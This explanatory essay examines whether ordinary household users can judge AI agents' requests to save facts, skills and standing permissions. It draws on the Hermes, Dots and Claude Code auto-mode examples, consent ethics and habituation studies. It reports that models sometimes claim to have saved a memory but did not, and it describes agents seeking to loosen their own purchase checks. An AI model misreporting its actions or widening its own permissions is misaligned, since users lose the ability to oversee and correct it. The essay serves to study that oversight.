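# What an ordinary household user can judge when an AI agent asks to keep something

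## What do agents keep, and when do they ask first?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for a user through tools and accounts, such as email, a calendar or a payment card. It can book a dentist appointment, for example, rather than just explain how to, as a chatbot would. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched personal agents called Dots on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed scheduling, travel arrangements and budgeting among their intended uses. OpenAI first offered them only on its more expensive plans. They reached the $20-a-month plan on 2 December, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Meta has a rival agent called Muse.

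Agents keep facts about the user, procedures that worked, and changes to their own rules, because an agent that started from nothing every morning would be tiresome to use. Sometimes an agent asks before it saves something, and sometimes it saves without asking. When it asks, the person who answers is often a household user, someone who uses an agent for domestic life and has no professional software background. Whether that person can judge the request depends a good deal on what the agent asks to keep and how much of it appears on the screen.

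### One household, three requests

Carol Whitby, an invented user, works in a bakery and has two children, Owen, who is ten, and Elsie, who is seven. Her agent can read her email and calendar, sign in to the school's website and pay with her card. In one week it sends her three approval requests (messages in which an agent, or the software around it, asks the user to allow or refuse something).

On Monday, after reading an email from the pediatrician's office, the agent asks whether it should remember that Elsie is allergic to penicillin. On Tuesday, it tops up the school lunch account, which takes a few tries because the school's payment site is awkward, and asks whether it may save the method for next time. On Friday, after Carol has said yes to a series of small purchases, it asks whether it can stop checking with her before spending less than $40, and this message ends with the same two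 buttons as the other two.

The allergy is a stored fact, something the agent saves and can use in later sessions. Most products call it a memory. Hermes Agent, a personal agent from the AI developer Nous Research, is the easiest example to follow because its documentation names the files. According to *Persistent Memory*, Hermes keeps stored facts in two short text files, one for the user's profile and one for the agent's own notes. The profile has room for 1,375 characters, typically five to ten entries. At the start of every session, the software copies both files into the system prompt, the text the model reads before the conversation begins. Elsie's allergy would therefore be in the prompt whether Carol asks about a sore throat or a cake recipe.

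The lunch account method is a skill, a saved procedure that the agent loads when a task calls for it. A skill is usually a text file of instructions, sometimes with program code. In Hermes, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*, each skill has its own folder with a main file of instructions and, where needed, scripts and reference material. The model starts with only a list of skill names and short descriptions, and opens a skill's full text when it judges that a task needs it. Hermes writes a skill when it has worked out a procedure with several steps, found a way past errors, or received a correction from the user. Carol's skill would probably record how to sign in, which child's account to pick, how much to add and where the site tends to fail. From then on the agent follows those steps instead of working them out again, which saves time if they are right but repeats any mistake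 in them.

The $40 request is for a self-change, a lasting edit to the agent's own instructions, existing skills or permissions. Specifically, the agent is asking for a standing permission, a rule that settles future requests in advance. Self-changes are not all stored in the same place. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* says the file that sets the agent's personality belongs to the user, and the software loads that file first when a session starts. The agent can, however, modify or delete any of its skills. The approval settings are in another file. Editing an instruction changes what the model reads, while changing a permission can remove a check that the software would have made regardless of what the model read.

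A note about the user may also change how the agent behaves. Nous Research's examples of things to save as memories include the user's preferences and corrections, and "Carol does not want to be asked about purchases under $40" reads like a preference. Saving it as a memory could not switch off a payment check built into the software, but it could lead the model not to ask wherever asking was left to its judgement. Carol would have no reason to notice that the request could have this effect.

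### Why keeping something is different from doing it once

Suppose the agent asks Carol if it can buy a $32 pair of school shoes. She can check the shoes, the size and the price. If she gets it wrong, the harm is fairly limited, because she either loses $32 or has to send the shoes back.

When an agent asks to keep something, the user is deciding about future uses. Carol probably has a doctor in mind when she says yes to the penicillin note. The agent may also use it to fill in a summer camp form, write to a babysitter or compare health insurance, and she might feel differently about each. The lunch skill was right on the Tuesday the agent wrote it, but the saved steps may be out of date once Elsie changes schools or Owen gets his own account. The $40 limit applies to each purchase, not to the month, so two $39 purchases a day would total $2,340 over thirty days.

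Approving a stored fact or a skill differs from the recurring approvals people already handle without much trouble, such as a standing order at the bank or one consent form for a whole year of school trips. A standing order fixes the payee, the amount and the date, so the person who signs it knows nearly everything about each later payment. With a stored fact or a skill, only the text is fixed, and the agent decides when it applies.

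Keeping also has the advantage that the user can often undo it. Hermes lets the user list, edit and delete what it has learned, and it archives deleted skills so the user can restore them. Money sent to a fraudulent shop may be harder to get back. But deleting an entry only prevents future uses, and Carol would first have to work out that an odd result in March came from something she approved in October.

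### How Hermes Agent asks

People run Hermes from a command line, a desktop app or a messaging service such as Telegram, and its main settings are in a text file, so it is not a typical household product. It is useful here because Nous Research describes Hermes's approval system in enough detail for a reader to follow one request from start to finish.

As installed, Hermes does not ask before keeping something. The approval setting for skills is off, so the agent creates and edits them freely. After a turn in the conversation, a background review goes back over what was said, looks for lessons, and may save a fact or amend a skill. By default, the user then sees a short line such as "Memory updated", without the content of the new memory. The user can choose a more detailed notice or turn notices off, though turning them off does not stop the review from saving changes.

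Suppose Carol's brother-in-law, who installed Hermes for her, turns on approval for skills. On Tuesday the agent finishes with the lunch account and tries to save its method. The software holds the new skill in a pending folder, where it stays even if the computer restarts. Carol types a command to list what is waiting and gets an identifier with a one-line gist, something like "new skill: top up school lunch account". A second command shows her the diff, a display of the lines added to and removed from a text. Because this skill is new, the diff is the whole file. She can approve or reject the skill, or use the single word "all" to approve or reject everything in the queue.

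How much she can judge depends on whether she opens the diff. Nous Research says skills are held in a queue instead of shown in the conversation because a skill file is too large to review inline. Hermes automatically checks the agent's own writing, but it warns about length only when the main file passes roughly 24,000 characters, or about 4,000 words of English. In a chat app, the software cuts the diff short, and reading the rest requires the command line, the dashboard or the pending file. Nous Research presents it as an ordinary option for people on messaging platforms to "approve a skill from its gist + metadata".

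Carol talks to her agent on her phone between customers, so in practice she would be approving a skill from its label alone. An accurate label could still omit something she would object to, such as the skill adding $50 each time when she had been adding $20. Reading the full text might not help either, because a skill file can also contain hidden text. Hermes has an optional scanner that looks for dangerous patterns in skills the agent writes, but turning on approval does not turn on the scanner.

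Edits and deletions of skills go through the same queue. If the agent later wants to change the lunch skill so that it tops up both children's accounts, Carol gets another gist and a shorter diff. One setting therefore covers both new skills and one form of self-change, the agent's changes to its existing skills, but it does not cover stored facts.

Those have their own approval setting, also off by default, which Nous Research presents as the remedy for an agent that has saved a wrong assumption about its user. With it on, the agent asks immediately about a fact that comes up while the user is working at the command line, and it shows the full entry because entries are short enough to read. Facts from anywhere else, including chat apps and the background review, wait in a list, where a tag marks the ones the agent decided to save on its own. The software also records the exact entry that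 a proposed edit or removal refers to, and it refuses to apply the change if that entry is different by the time the user approves, so Carol cannot approve the removal of one note and lose another. Even when the setting is off, edits and removals proposed by the background review wait for approval, but new facts from the same review do not.

That protection matters because the files are small and fill up. When a new entry doesn't fit, Hermes prompts the agent to remove or shorten older ones. Under the default settings, an agent could trim the penicillin note in the middle of a conversation, without asking Carol, to make room for her preferred airline seat. With approval on, the agent would at least have to wait for her to approve the change.

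Even after a yes, the agent may not have kept anything. Nous Research warns that models sometimes say they will remember something but never save it, and that small models do this often. It advises opening the file to check. That seems like sound advice for an allergy, though probably few parents would follow it.

Hermes shows short items in full and long items in summary, which is a sensible way to fit text onto a screen. But this means that how much Carol sees depends on an item's length, not on what could go wrong with it. She sees the full text of a note about an airline seat, but only one line about a lunch skill that moves money.

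### What the consumer products ask about

Dots ask about a different set of things. A new dot can use only its own computer in OpenAI's data centres, and it requests access to other tools as tasks require them. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found these requests natural and unobtrusive. But Voorhees is a technology writer who runs scripts on several Macs and had used dots for only a few days, so this is weak evidence of how Carol would find the requests in month three.

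OpenAI lets users decide much of what an agent may do without asking. The launch entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) says that the person who sets up a dot chooses its goal, which apps to connect and how much it may do without checking back. For connected apps in ChatGPT generally, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that control when ChatGPT may read from an account or act in it. Users can set account-wide defaults before connecting a particular app. With the to-do list app Todoist, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it changes anything on a user's list, but Todoist tells customers who tire of this that they can change how often ChatGPT asks. A household user who makes it ask less often has granted a standing permission, probably without thinking of it that way.

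Saving works differently. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, when memory is on, ChatGPT can remember relevant preferences and details from past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, so an email from the pediatrician could be a source. In 2026 OpenAI also began to roll out a memory system called Dreaming, which combines information from past conversations and updates its picture of the user automatically, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Earlier versions relied mainly on facts that people had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. With this design, users consent mostly by leaving a general switch on, so Carol might never get Monday's question.

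These descriptions concern ChatGPT as a whole. A dot also has a memory, which carries over when its owner texts it from a phone, but OpenAI's launch entry contains nothing about what a dot saves without asking. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that the redesigned app has a new activity view where users can watch, stop or redirect a dot's background work. That view is not the same as a list of what the dot has kept.

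OpenAI describes skills much as Nous Research does, as a way to turn a repeated task into a reusable workflow. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) framed the September launch of Dots as a challenge to Meta's Muse, a direct competitor. Muse is a separate design, so OpenAI's defaults don't show what Meta's agent saves or when it asks.

In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase an agent makes through the Wallet, its payment feature for US customers. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and confirms with something like a fingerprint or a face scan. Of all the approvals described here, this one is closest to the school shoes, because the person paying sees a single purchase and its price.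 It also rules out Friday's request, since a check on every purchase leaves no room for a rule that lets through anything under $40. This may change, because Steele adds that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control, and a spending threshold would be an obvious place to begin.

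## What would make an approval informed?

Once Carol taps yes under Monday's question about penicillin, the software saves the note. Her approval was informed only if she understood what would follow and could have refused, and the tap can't show either. Doctors and medical researchers have worried about this for decades, because it is easy to collect a signature from someone who understood very little.

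### The conditions, applied to the penicillin note

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, the bioethicists Faden and Beauchamp (1986) set out five elements of informed consent that most writers on the subject accept: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Someone tells the patient what the treatment involves, she understands it, nobody forces her, she is capable of making this kind of decision, and she agrees.

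Faden and Beauchamp think the list makes a poor definition because law and medicine have built it around what the doctor has to disclose. A physician who needs an operation may already understand it without any disclosure. They say a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorizes something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. They reserve the term for medicine and research but accept that the concept could be extended to any authorization of this kind.

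The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, has an overlapping definition of consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)* explains that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not enough. Carol pays in dollars, so the GDPR probably doesn't protect her, but its definition is still a useful standard. A user who merely leaves a memory setting on, as many ChatGPT users do, has not consented in this sense. The memory may still be lawful, because consent is only one of the grounds on which the GDPR lets a company process personal data.

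Disclosure is the weakest part of Monday's request. "Should I remember that Elsie is allergic to penicillin?" tells Carol a fact she already knew and leaves out what she doesn't know, such as who else may receive the note and how long the agent will keep it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial agents, suggests a short notice at the moment of saving that gives the category of information, its purpose, how long it will be kept and the risks. That would supply much of the missing information, but no notice could list everything the agent might later work out from Elsie's allergy and next year's emails. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents can infer sensitive information, for example about a user's health when the user turns down a suggested run.

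A user can read an approval request and still not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval request showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. One such command looked like routine setup, but approving it let the agent run whatever code the script contained. A fair test of Carol's understanding would be whether she could answer a question like "Might the summer camp see this?"

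Whether Carol's yes is voluntary depends on what happens if she says no. According to the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, consent is invalid if people feel compelled to give it or will suffer for refusing (EDPB, 2026). If the agent refused to book Elsie's appointment until Carol agreed to the note, Carol would have good reason to complain. Having to type the allergy in again next time seems more like an ordinary consequence of saying no.

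Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, and say it comes in degrees. They note that the standards for a competent baker differ from those for a competent magician. Carol is badly placed to check whether a saved script handles her school password safely, but very well placed to confirm that Elsie reacts to penicillin. So it makes little sense to ask whether she is generally competent to supervise an agent.

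The last condition is authorization, which requires more than going along with a request. Someone who authorizes an action takes on some responsibility for it and hands over the authority to carry it out. If Carol taps yes to get the message off her screen before the next customer, she has given in to the request without authorizing much. But an authorization can be very broad and still be informed. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient may knowingly leave every medical decision to the doctor. Carol could likewise tell her agent to remember whatever it finds useful, provided she understood that she was doing so.

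An institution can have its own, lower standard for consent. Faden and Beauchamp describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient had not. They call this effective consent because it satisfies the institution's rules. Carol's tap is effective consent in the same sense, because it satisfies the software's rules.

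### How much people understand when they agree

People who join clinical trials have good reason to understand what they are approving, because their own health is at stake, and staff are usually available to answer questions. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that had questioned 135 groups of patients, parents and other participants. About 76% understood that they could leave the trial at any time, 55% could name at least one risk, and only 52% understood randomization, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. Understanding had not improved in 30 years.

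Those figures could be too high, because people did better on multiple-choice questions than when they had to answer in their own words, and some may have been guessing. They could also be too low, because the longer researchers waited before asking, the fewer people could name a risk, and some may have understood at the time and then forgotten.

Attempts to improve understanding have had mixed results. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura et al., 2013) reviewed randomized trials of 54 such attempts. Rewritten forms raised understanding scores the most, by an average of 1.73 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). Longer conversations raised them by 0.53, while videos and other multimedia made no clear difference. The average for rewritten forms is less impressive than it looks, since only 41% of them produced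 a significant improvement individually. The result for conversations is probably the most relevant to agents, because an agent can readily answer questions, though it would be answering questions about its own request.

Newer trials of video have had similar results. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,535 people to an 11-page online consent form, either alone or with one of three videos of about 13 minutes. Among those who agreed to take part, about 86% got at least five of seven questions right, and the videos made no significant difference.

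The obvious alternative is to shorten the text, as Hermes does when it shows a one-line gist of a skill. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 US adults one of three forms about the same stroke drug trial and then asked them 14 questions. Readers of the original 21-page form got 65.7% right. Readers of a 14-page version in plain words, with tables and timelines, got 79.3%. Readers of a three-page version, which was as easy to read as the 14-page one, got 69.3%, which was not significantly better than the original. The participants were imagining that they were patients, and they couldn't look back at the form while answering, so real patients might do better or worse. But the result suggests that a summary may not be enough. Emanuel and colleagues also cite evidence that people who get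 a short summary on top of a full form routinely ignore the full form, and a gist with a diff behind it seems very similar.

Their successful form was also long, at 3,941 words, and would take an average adult about 17 minutes to read. Hermes doesn't warn that a skill is long until it reaches roughly that length.

Asking Carol whether she felt informed wouldn't help much either. In the same trial, 95% of participants felt well informed or very well informed, but the average score was 71%. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% answered correctly when they had to draw an inference. Only one question required an inference, so its wording may explain the gap. Still, judging a stored fact requires inference too. Carol can easily read the words "allergic to penicillin",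 but it is harder to work out where they might turn up.

Online services have less reason than medical researchers to want people to read what they agree to. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. According to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, all of them were undergraduates. Three quarters (74%) took a quick option that skipped the privacy policy. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms included sharing data with employers and the National Security Agency, and handing over a first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 98% missed these clauses and 93% agreed to the terms. Those who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms.

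The experiment doesn't show that the students were foolish. Reading every online contract would take up much of a person's life, and no court would have enforced a clause giving NameDrop a baby. The experiment is also less relevant to Monday's request, which Carol can read in three seconds, than to Tuesday's, where the saved method for the lunch account may run to several pages.

### One decision at a time

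*Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) argues that people couldn't manage their privacy this way even if, like a more diligent Carol, they read everything. Privacy law largely gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of their data. But those costs and benefits often depend on all the data that has accumulated, so a person deciding about one item can't see them. Elsie's allergy, the name of Owen's school, Carol's shifts and the dates of the family holiday are each fairly harmless, but a stranger who had all four could work out when the house is empty and what to say to the school secretary.

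The number of decisions is also a problem. Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox* describes Solove's later argument that managing one's privacy is an endless project that doesn't scale, and that perfectly rational people will fail at it. If that is right, an agent that asked Carol about every stored fact would give her more work without giving her much more control.

Solove doesn't think there is an easy solution, because the obvious alternative, letting somebody else decide, takes the choice away from Carol completely. As a compromise, Solove (2023) proposes in *Murky Consent* that we treat most privacy consent as largely fictional and let it authorize only a weak and restricted use of the data. Carol's yes might then allow the agent to mention the allergy to a clinic, but it wouldn't allow every use someone later thinks of.

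Partial understanding is often enough. Faden and Beauchamp ask for substantial understanding and reject the view that true informed consent is never possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* similarly distinguishes fully informed consent from sufficiently informed consent. People accept anesthetics without knowing how they work, and Carol doesn't need to know what a system prompt is to decide that her agent should know about the penicillin allergy. A gap in her understanding matters if filling it would have changed her answer. Knowing the file's name almost certainly wouldn't have changed it, but knowing that the agent could bring up the allergy while comparing health insurance might have.

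This reply seems right for a single note, but it is much less convincing for the fortieth, because Carol could understand each request well enough and still never have considered all forty notes together.

### A test that can be scored

Comprehension studies measure what people know, but the purpose of an approval is to stop bad requests and let good ones through. A more direct test is to give users a mixture of good and bad requests and count how many of each they refuse. Let H be the share of bad requests that a user refuses, and F the share of good requests that the user refuses. Both numbers are needed to judge a user, because someone who refuses everything has a perfect H but also refuses every good request, which makes the agent useless.

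Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines H and F into one measure of ability, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 16% of it lies more than one standard deviation below the middle, so z(16%) is about −1, and z(84%) is about +1. Suppose every request gives Carol some feeling that something is wrong, and the feeling is usually stronger for bad requests. The strength of the feeling forms one bell curve for good requests and another for bad ones, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a person with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds apart at all. A user who refused 84% of bad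 requests and 16% of good ones would have a d′ of about 2.

As an example, suppose a user with an H of 13.6% and an F of 3% receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are bad. Both rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but the first is from an experiment with paid testers of a coding agent, and the second is the share of all permission requests that the agent's ordinary users refuse. Combining them therefore gives only an illustration.

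This user refuses an average of 1.4 of the 10 bad requests and approves the other 8.6. The user also refuses about 30 of the 990 good ones, so fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 31 refusals is of a bad request. The refusal rates are 13.6% for bad requests (z of about −1.10) and 3% for good ones (z of about −1.88). That gives a d′ of about 0.8, which means the user can tell good requests from bad ones to some extent, but not well.

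The approval rate is 96.9%, which sounds like rubber-stamping, or approving without examining what is approved. But two very different people could have the same rate:

| User | Bad requests refused (of 10) | Good requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad request, a little overcautious | 10 | 21 | 96.9% | about 3.7 |
| The user in the illustration | 1.4 | 29.7 | 96.9% | about 0.8 |
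| Refuses 31 requests at random | 0.3 | 30.7 | 96.9% | 0 |

(An H of 100% would make d′ infinite. The top row therefore uses a standard correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes: add half a refusal to each count and one to each total.)

A user who made no mistakes would approve 99% of these requests, since 99% of them are good. So a company can't tell whether its users are careful from a high approval rate or from the fact that they refuse some requests. Accuracy doesn't show this either, because someone who approved all 1,000 without looking would be right 99% of the time, while the user in the illustration would be right only about 96%.

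H on its own has a similar weakness, because it depends on how readily a person refuses as well as on how much they notice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI system can shift how much evidence people demand before they act, and that the usual measures won't show it. Suppose a stern warning made the illustrative user much quicker to refuse but no better at spotting trouble. With d′ still at 0.8, H could rise to about 65%, but F would rise to about 35%. The user would now stop six or seven of the bad requests but turn down about 345 good ones, and few people would keep using an agent if they were refusing that many good requests.

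How readily Carol ought to refuse depends on how rare bad requests are and what each kind of mistake costs. Leaving aside any reward for correct answers, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* comes down to this:

threshold = (good requests ÷ bad requests) × (cost of refusing a good one ÷ cost of approving a bad one)

The threshold is how many times more likely the warning signs must be in a bad request than in a good one before a user should refuse. If 990 of every 1,000 requests are good, 10 are bad, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the threshold is 99. She should then approve nearly everything, which is about right for notes on airline seats. If approving a bad request would do 99 times as much harm as refusing a good one, as it easily could with a note about a child's allergy, the threshold falls to 1, and she should refuse whenever the signs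 are more likely in a bad request than in a good one.

To calculate H, researchers have to know which requests were bad, so they usually plant harmful ones and see whether people refuse them. This works well for requests that would delete files or send money to a thief, but less well for the penicillin note, which one parent would want every babysitter to see and another would want to keep within the family.

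## What happens to attention when requests repeat?

Carol probably read Monday's question about penicillin with some care. She is less likely to read the hundredth request as carefully, because people pay less attention to a message after seeing it many times, an effect called habituation.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, explain habituation roughly as follows. The first time a person sees something, the brain forms a model of it. It automatically compares later sightings with the model, and if they match, the person responds less. The model fades during a break, so some of the response returns, and a change in appearance can also revive it. Even single-celled organisms habituate, which is useful because it saves effort for new things. But a dangerous approval request may look just like the safe ones, with the same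 box and two buttons.

People also stop responding to warnings for reasons other than habituation. Someone who has seen no harm follow a hundred warnings may expect the same of the next one, and a busy person may decide that reading isn't worth the time. An observer would see the same quick tap in each case. A new design might help a user who has habituated, but it would do little for one who has correctly noticed that the warnings are usually wrong.

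### Phone permissions and browser warnings

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installing it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. The researchers could classify the attention of 24 of the people they watched. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

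Three of the ten people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. One woman used to worry when apps requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying. A few recollections are weak evidence of habituation, but people had many chances to habituate because about 90% of apps showed a permission warning.

Many users didn't understand the permissions either. Survey respondents each answered three questions about what permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of answers were at least partly right. Still, people who said they had looked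 at permissions the last time they installed an app averaged only 30%, against 19% for everyone else.

Most people relied on other users instead. In the laboratory, 22 of the 25 participants considered reviews, and Felt and colleagues suggested that the few who understood permissions could protect the rest by writing about them in reviews. Reviews can't help Carol with a skill her agent has written only for her, because nobody else has seen it.

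Browser warnings did better. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what happened after 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from people who had agreed to share it. Some of the warnings concerned malicious software or phishing, in which a site poses as another to steal passwords. Others appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity. That can mean that somebody is intercepting the connection, but it can also mean that the site's owner has set something up badly. Users clicked past the following shares of warnings:

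| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People do heed some warnings. Most users turned back when they saw warnings about malicious software and phishing, which filled the whole page and were almost always right. Users clicked past many more of the identity warnings, which were much less reliable.

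Part of the difference between the browsers comes from how often they showed the warning. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. That person clicks past 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, though they behave the same way in both. An agent that keeps asking about something its user has already settled will produce a high approval rate in the same way.

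Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked past the most common identity warning 82% of the time, compared with 57% for a rarer warning about expired certificates. About half of the clicks past the common warning came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This fits habituation but doesn't prove it. An expired certificate may surprise people more because the site worked normally the week before.

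Adding a click to an approval request isn't a reliable deterrent. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about malicious software and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users got past more of the warnings. People opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings, which is one more reason to doubt that many Hermes users will open the diff behind a gist.

### How quickly attention falls, and what brings it back

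Brain scans show habituation more directly. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014), in *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply as people saw the same warnings again. It also dropped for pictures of ordinary software, though less. They concluded that habituation comes from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans in one experiment and mouse tracking in another to test a warning whose appearance kept changing. People habituated to it substantially less.

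Each of those experiments took place in a single session. Vance and colleagues instead scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes at the same time each day for five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form, and another 20 in four different versions, which added a symbol, a red background or some movement. Attention dropped markedly at the second showing and kept falling through the week, though it fell less for the varied warnings.

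Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) reported the same scans in more detail in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. On the first day, participants' eyes paused on an image an average of 9.1 times. By the fifth day, the average had fallen to 7.4. A night's rest restored some attention, but not enough to make up for the decline, and by the last day the scans showed no significant recovery.

The same researchers also ran a field experiment, because viewing 260 images in a scanner differs from everyday phone use. For 15 weekdays, 102 students chose and installed three apps a day on their own phones, from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. The students were told not to install any app that asked for permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They passed a quiz on this list and were warned that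 they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

At the start, the students refused 87% of the forbidden requests. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55%, and those who saw a changing design refused 76%. Refusals fell even though the students saw fewer than five permission messages a day and knew exactly which requests to refuse.

The students who saw the unchanging design may, however, have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the same was true of the students who saw the changing design, and they went on refusing much more often. That is good evidence that appearance mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in refusals in the other group was habituation and how much was a reasonable lesson from experience.

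Their statistical model also gives a rate of decline. The odds of refusal are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting. For students who saw the unchanging design, the fitted odds after n messages were approximately:

odds of refusal = 8 × e^(−0.027n)

Each message lowered the odds of refusing by less than 3%, too little for anyone to notice. But an average student saw about 71 messages in three weeks, and by then the odds had fallen from 8 to about 1.2, or a 54% chance. At three requests a week, Carol would take more than five months to see that many.

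Her attention might hold up better than the students' did, because her requests would be further apart. In the same model, the odds of refusal were about twice as high after a break of a day or more. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the true effect could be close to zero.

Changing the design also has limits, since refusals still fell by 11 percentage points among students who saw the varied messages. And a user who has stopped looking may miss a change in the content. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only 14% of people immediately noticed when the message changed in a dialog box they had seen many times in quick succession. If Carol's agent always asked to add $20 to the lunch account and one day asked to add $200, she might well tap yes before she saw the extra zero.

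### One dangerous command among many prompts

The illustrative user's 13.6% refusal rate for bad requests comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and by default it used to ask the user before running many commands. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers to work in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but didn't know what was being evaluated.

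Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused it. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, an automated check in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions, and this blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

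| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely made up for the check's mistakes, refusing only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% with the check alone.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance stayed level. This looks like habituation, though Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the planted prompt. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before it appeared, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than habituation.

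Even fairly fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, and I find that early figure more striking than the decline itself.

Habituation can't explain that. The students in the app experiment started at 87%, and the most likely reason for the difference is that they had a short list of things to refuse, while the testers had to recognize danger for themselves. Over time, the odds of refusal fell by a factor of about four among the testers and between five and six among the students. The groups and tasks were very different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that knowing what to look for matters at least as much as staying alert.

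Anthropic's testers had none of their own files or money at stake in the experiment, and they had a task to finish. In an older laboratory study of browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt discuss, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. People protecting their own photos might therefore do better than the testers did. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

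The requests were also technical commands. Carol would probably do even worse with those, but she might do much better with "Send $400 to this account?" Other experiments have tested people without software backgrounds on requests more like that one.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result can't show whether one tester in seven catches nearly everything or every tester catches about one command in seven. If some people are reliably good at catching these commands, it would make sense for a household to let its most careful adult handle the agent's requests.

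The 89% means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put that rate at 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default. But it had also conceded in the earlier account that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

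### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, and the rejection rate as a sign that they read other kinds of request more carefully.

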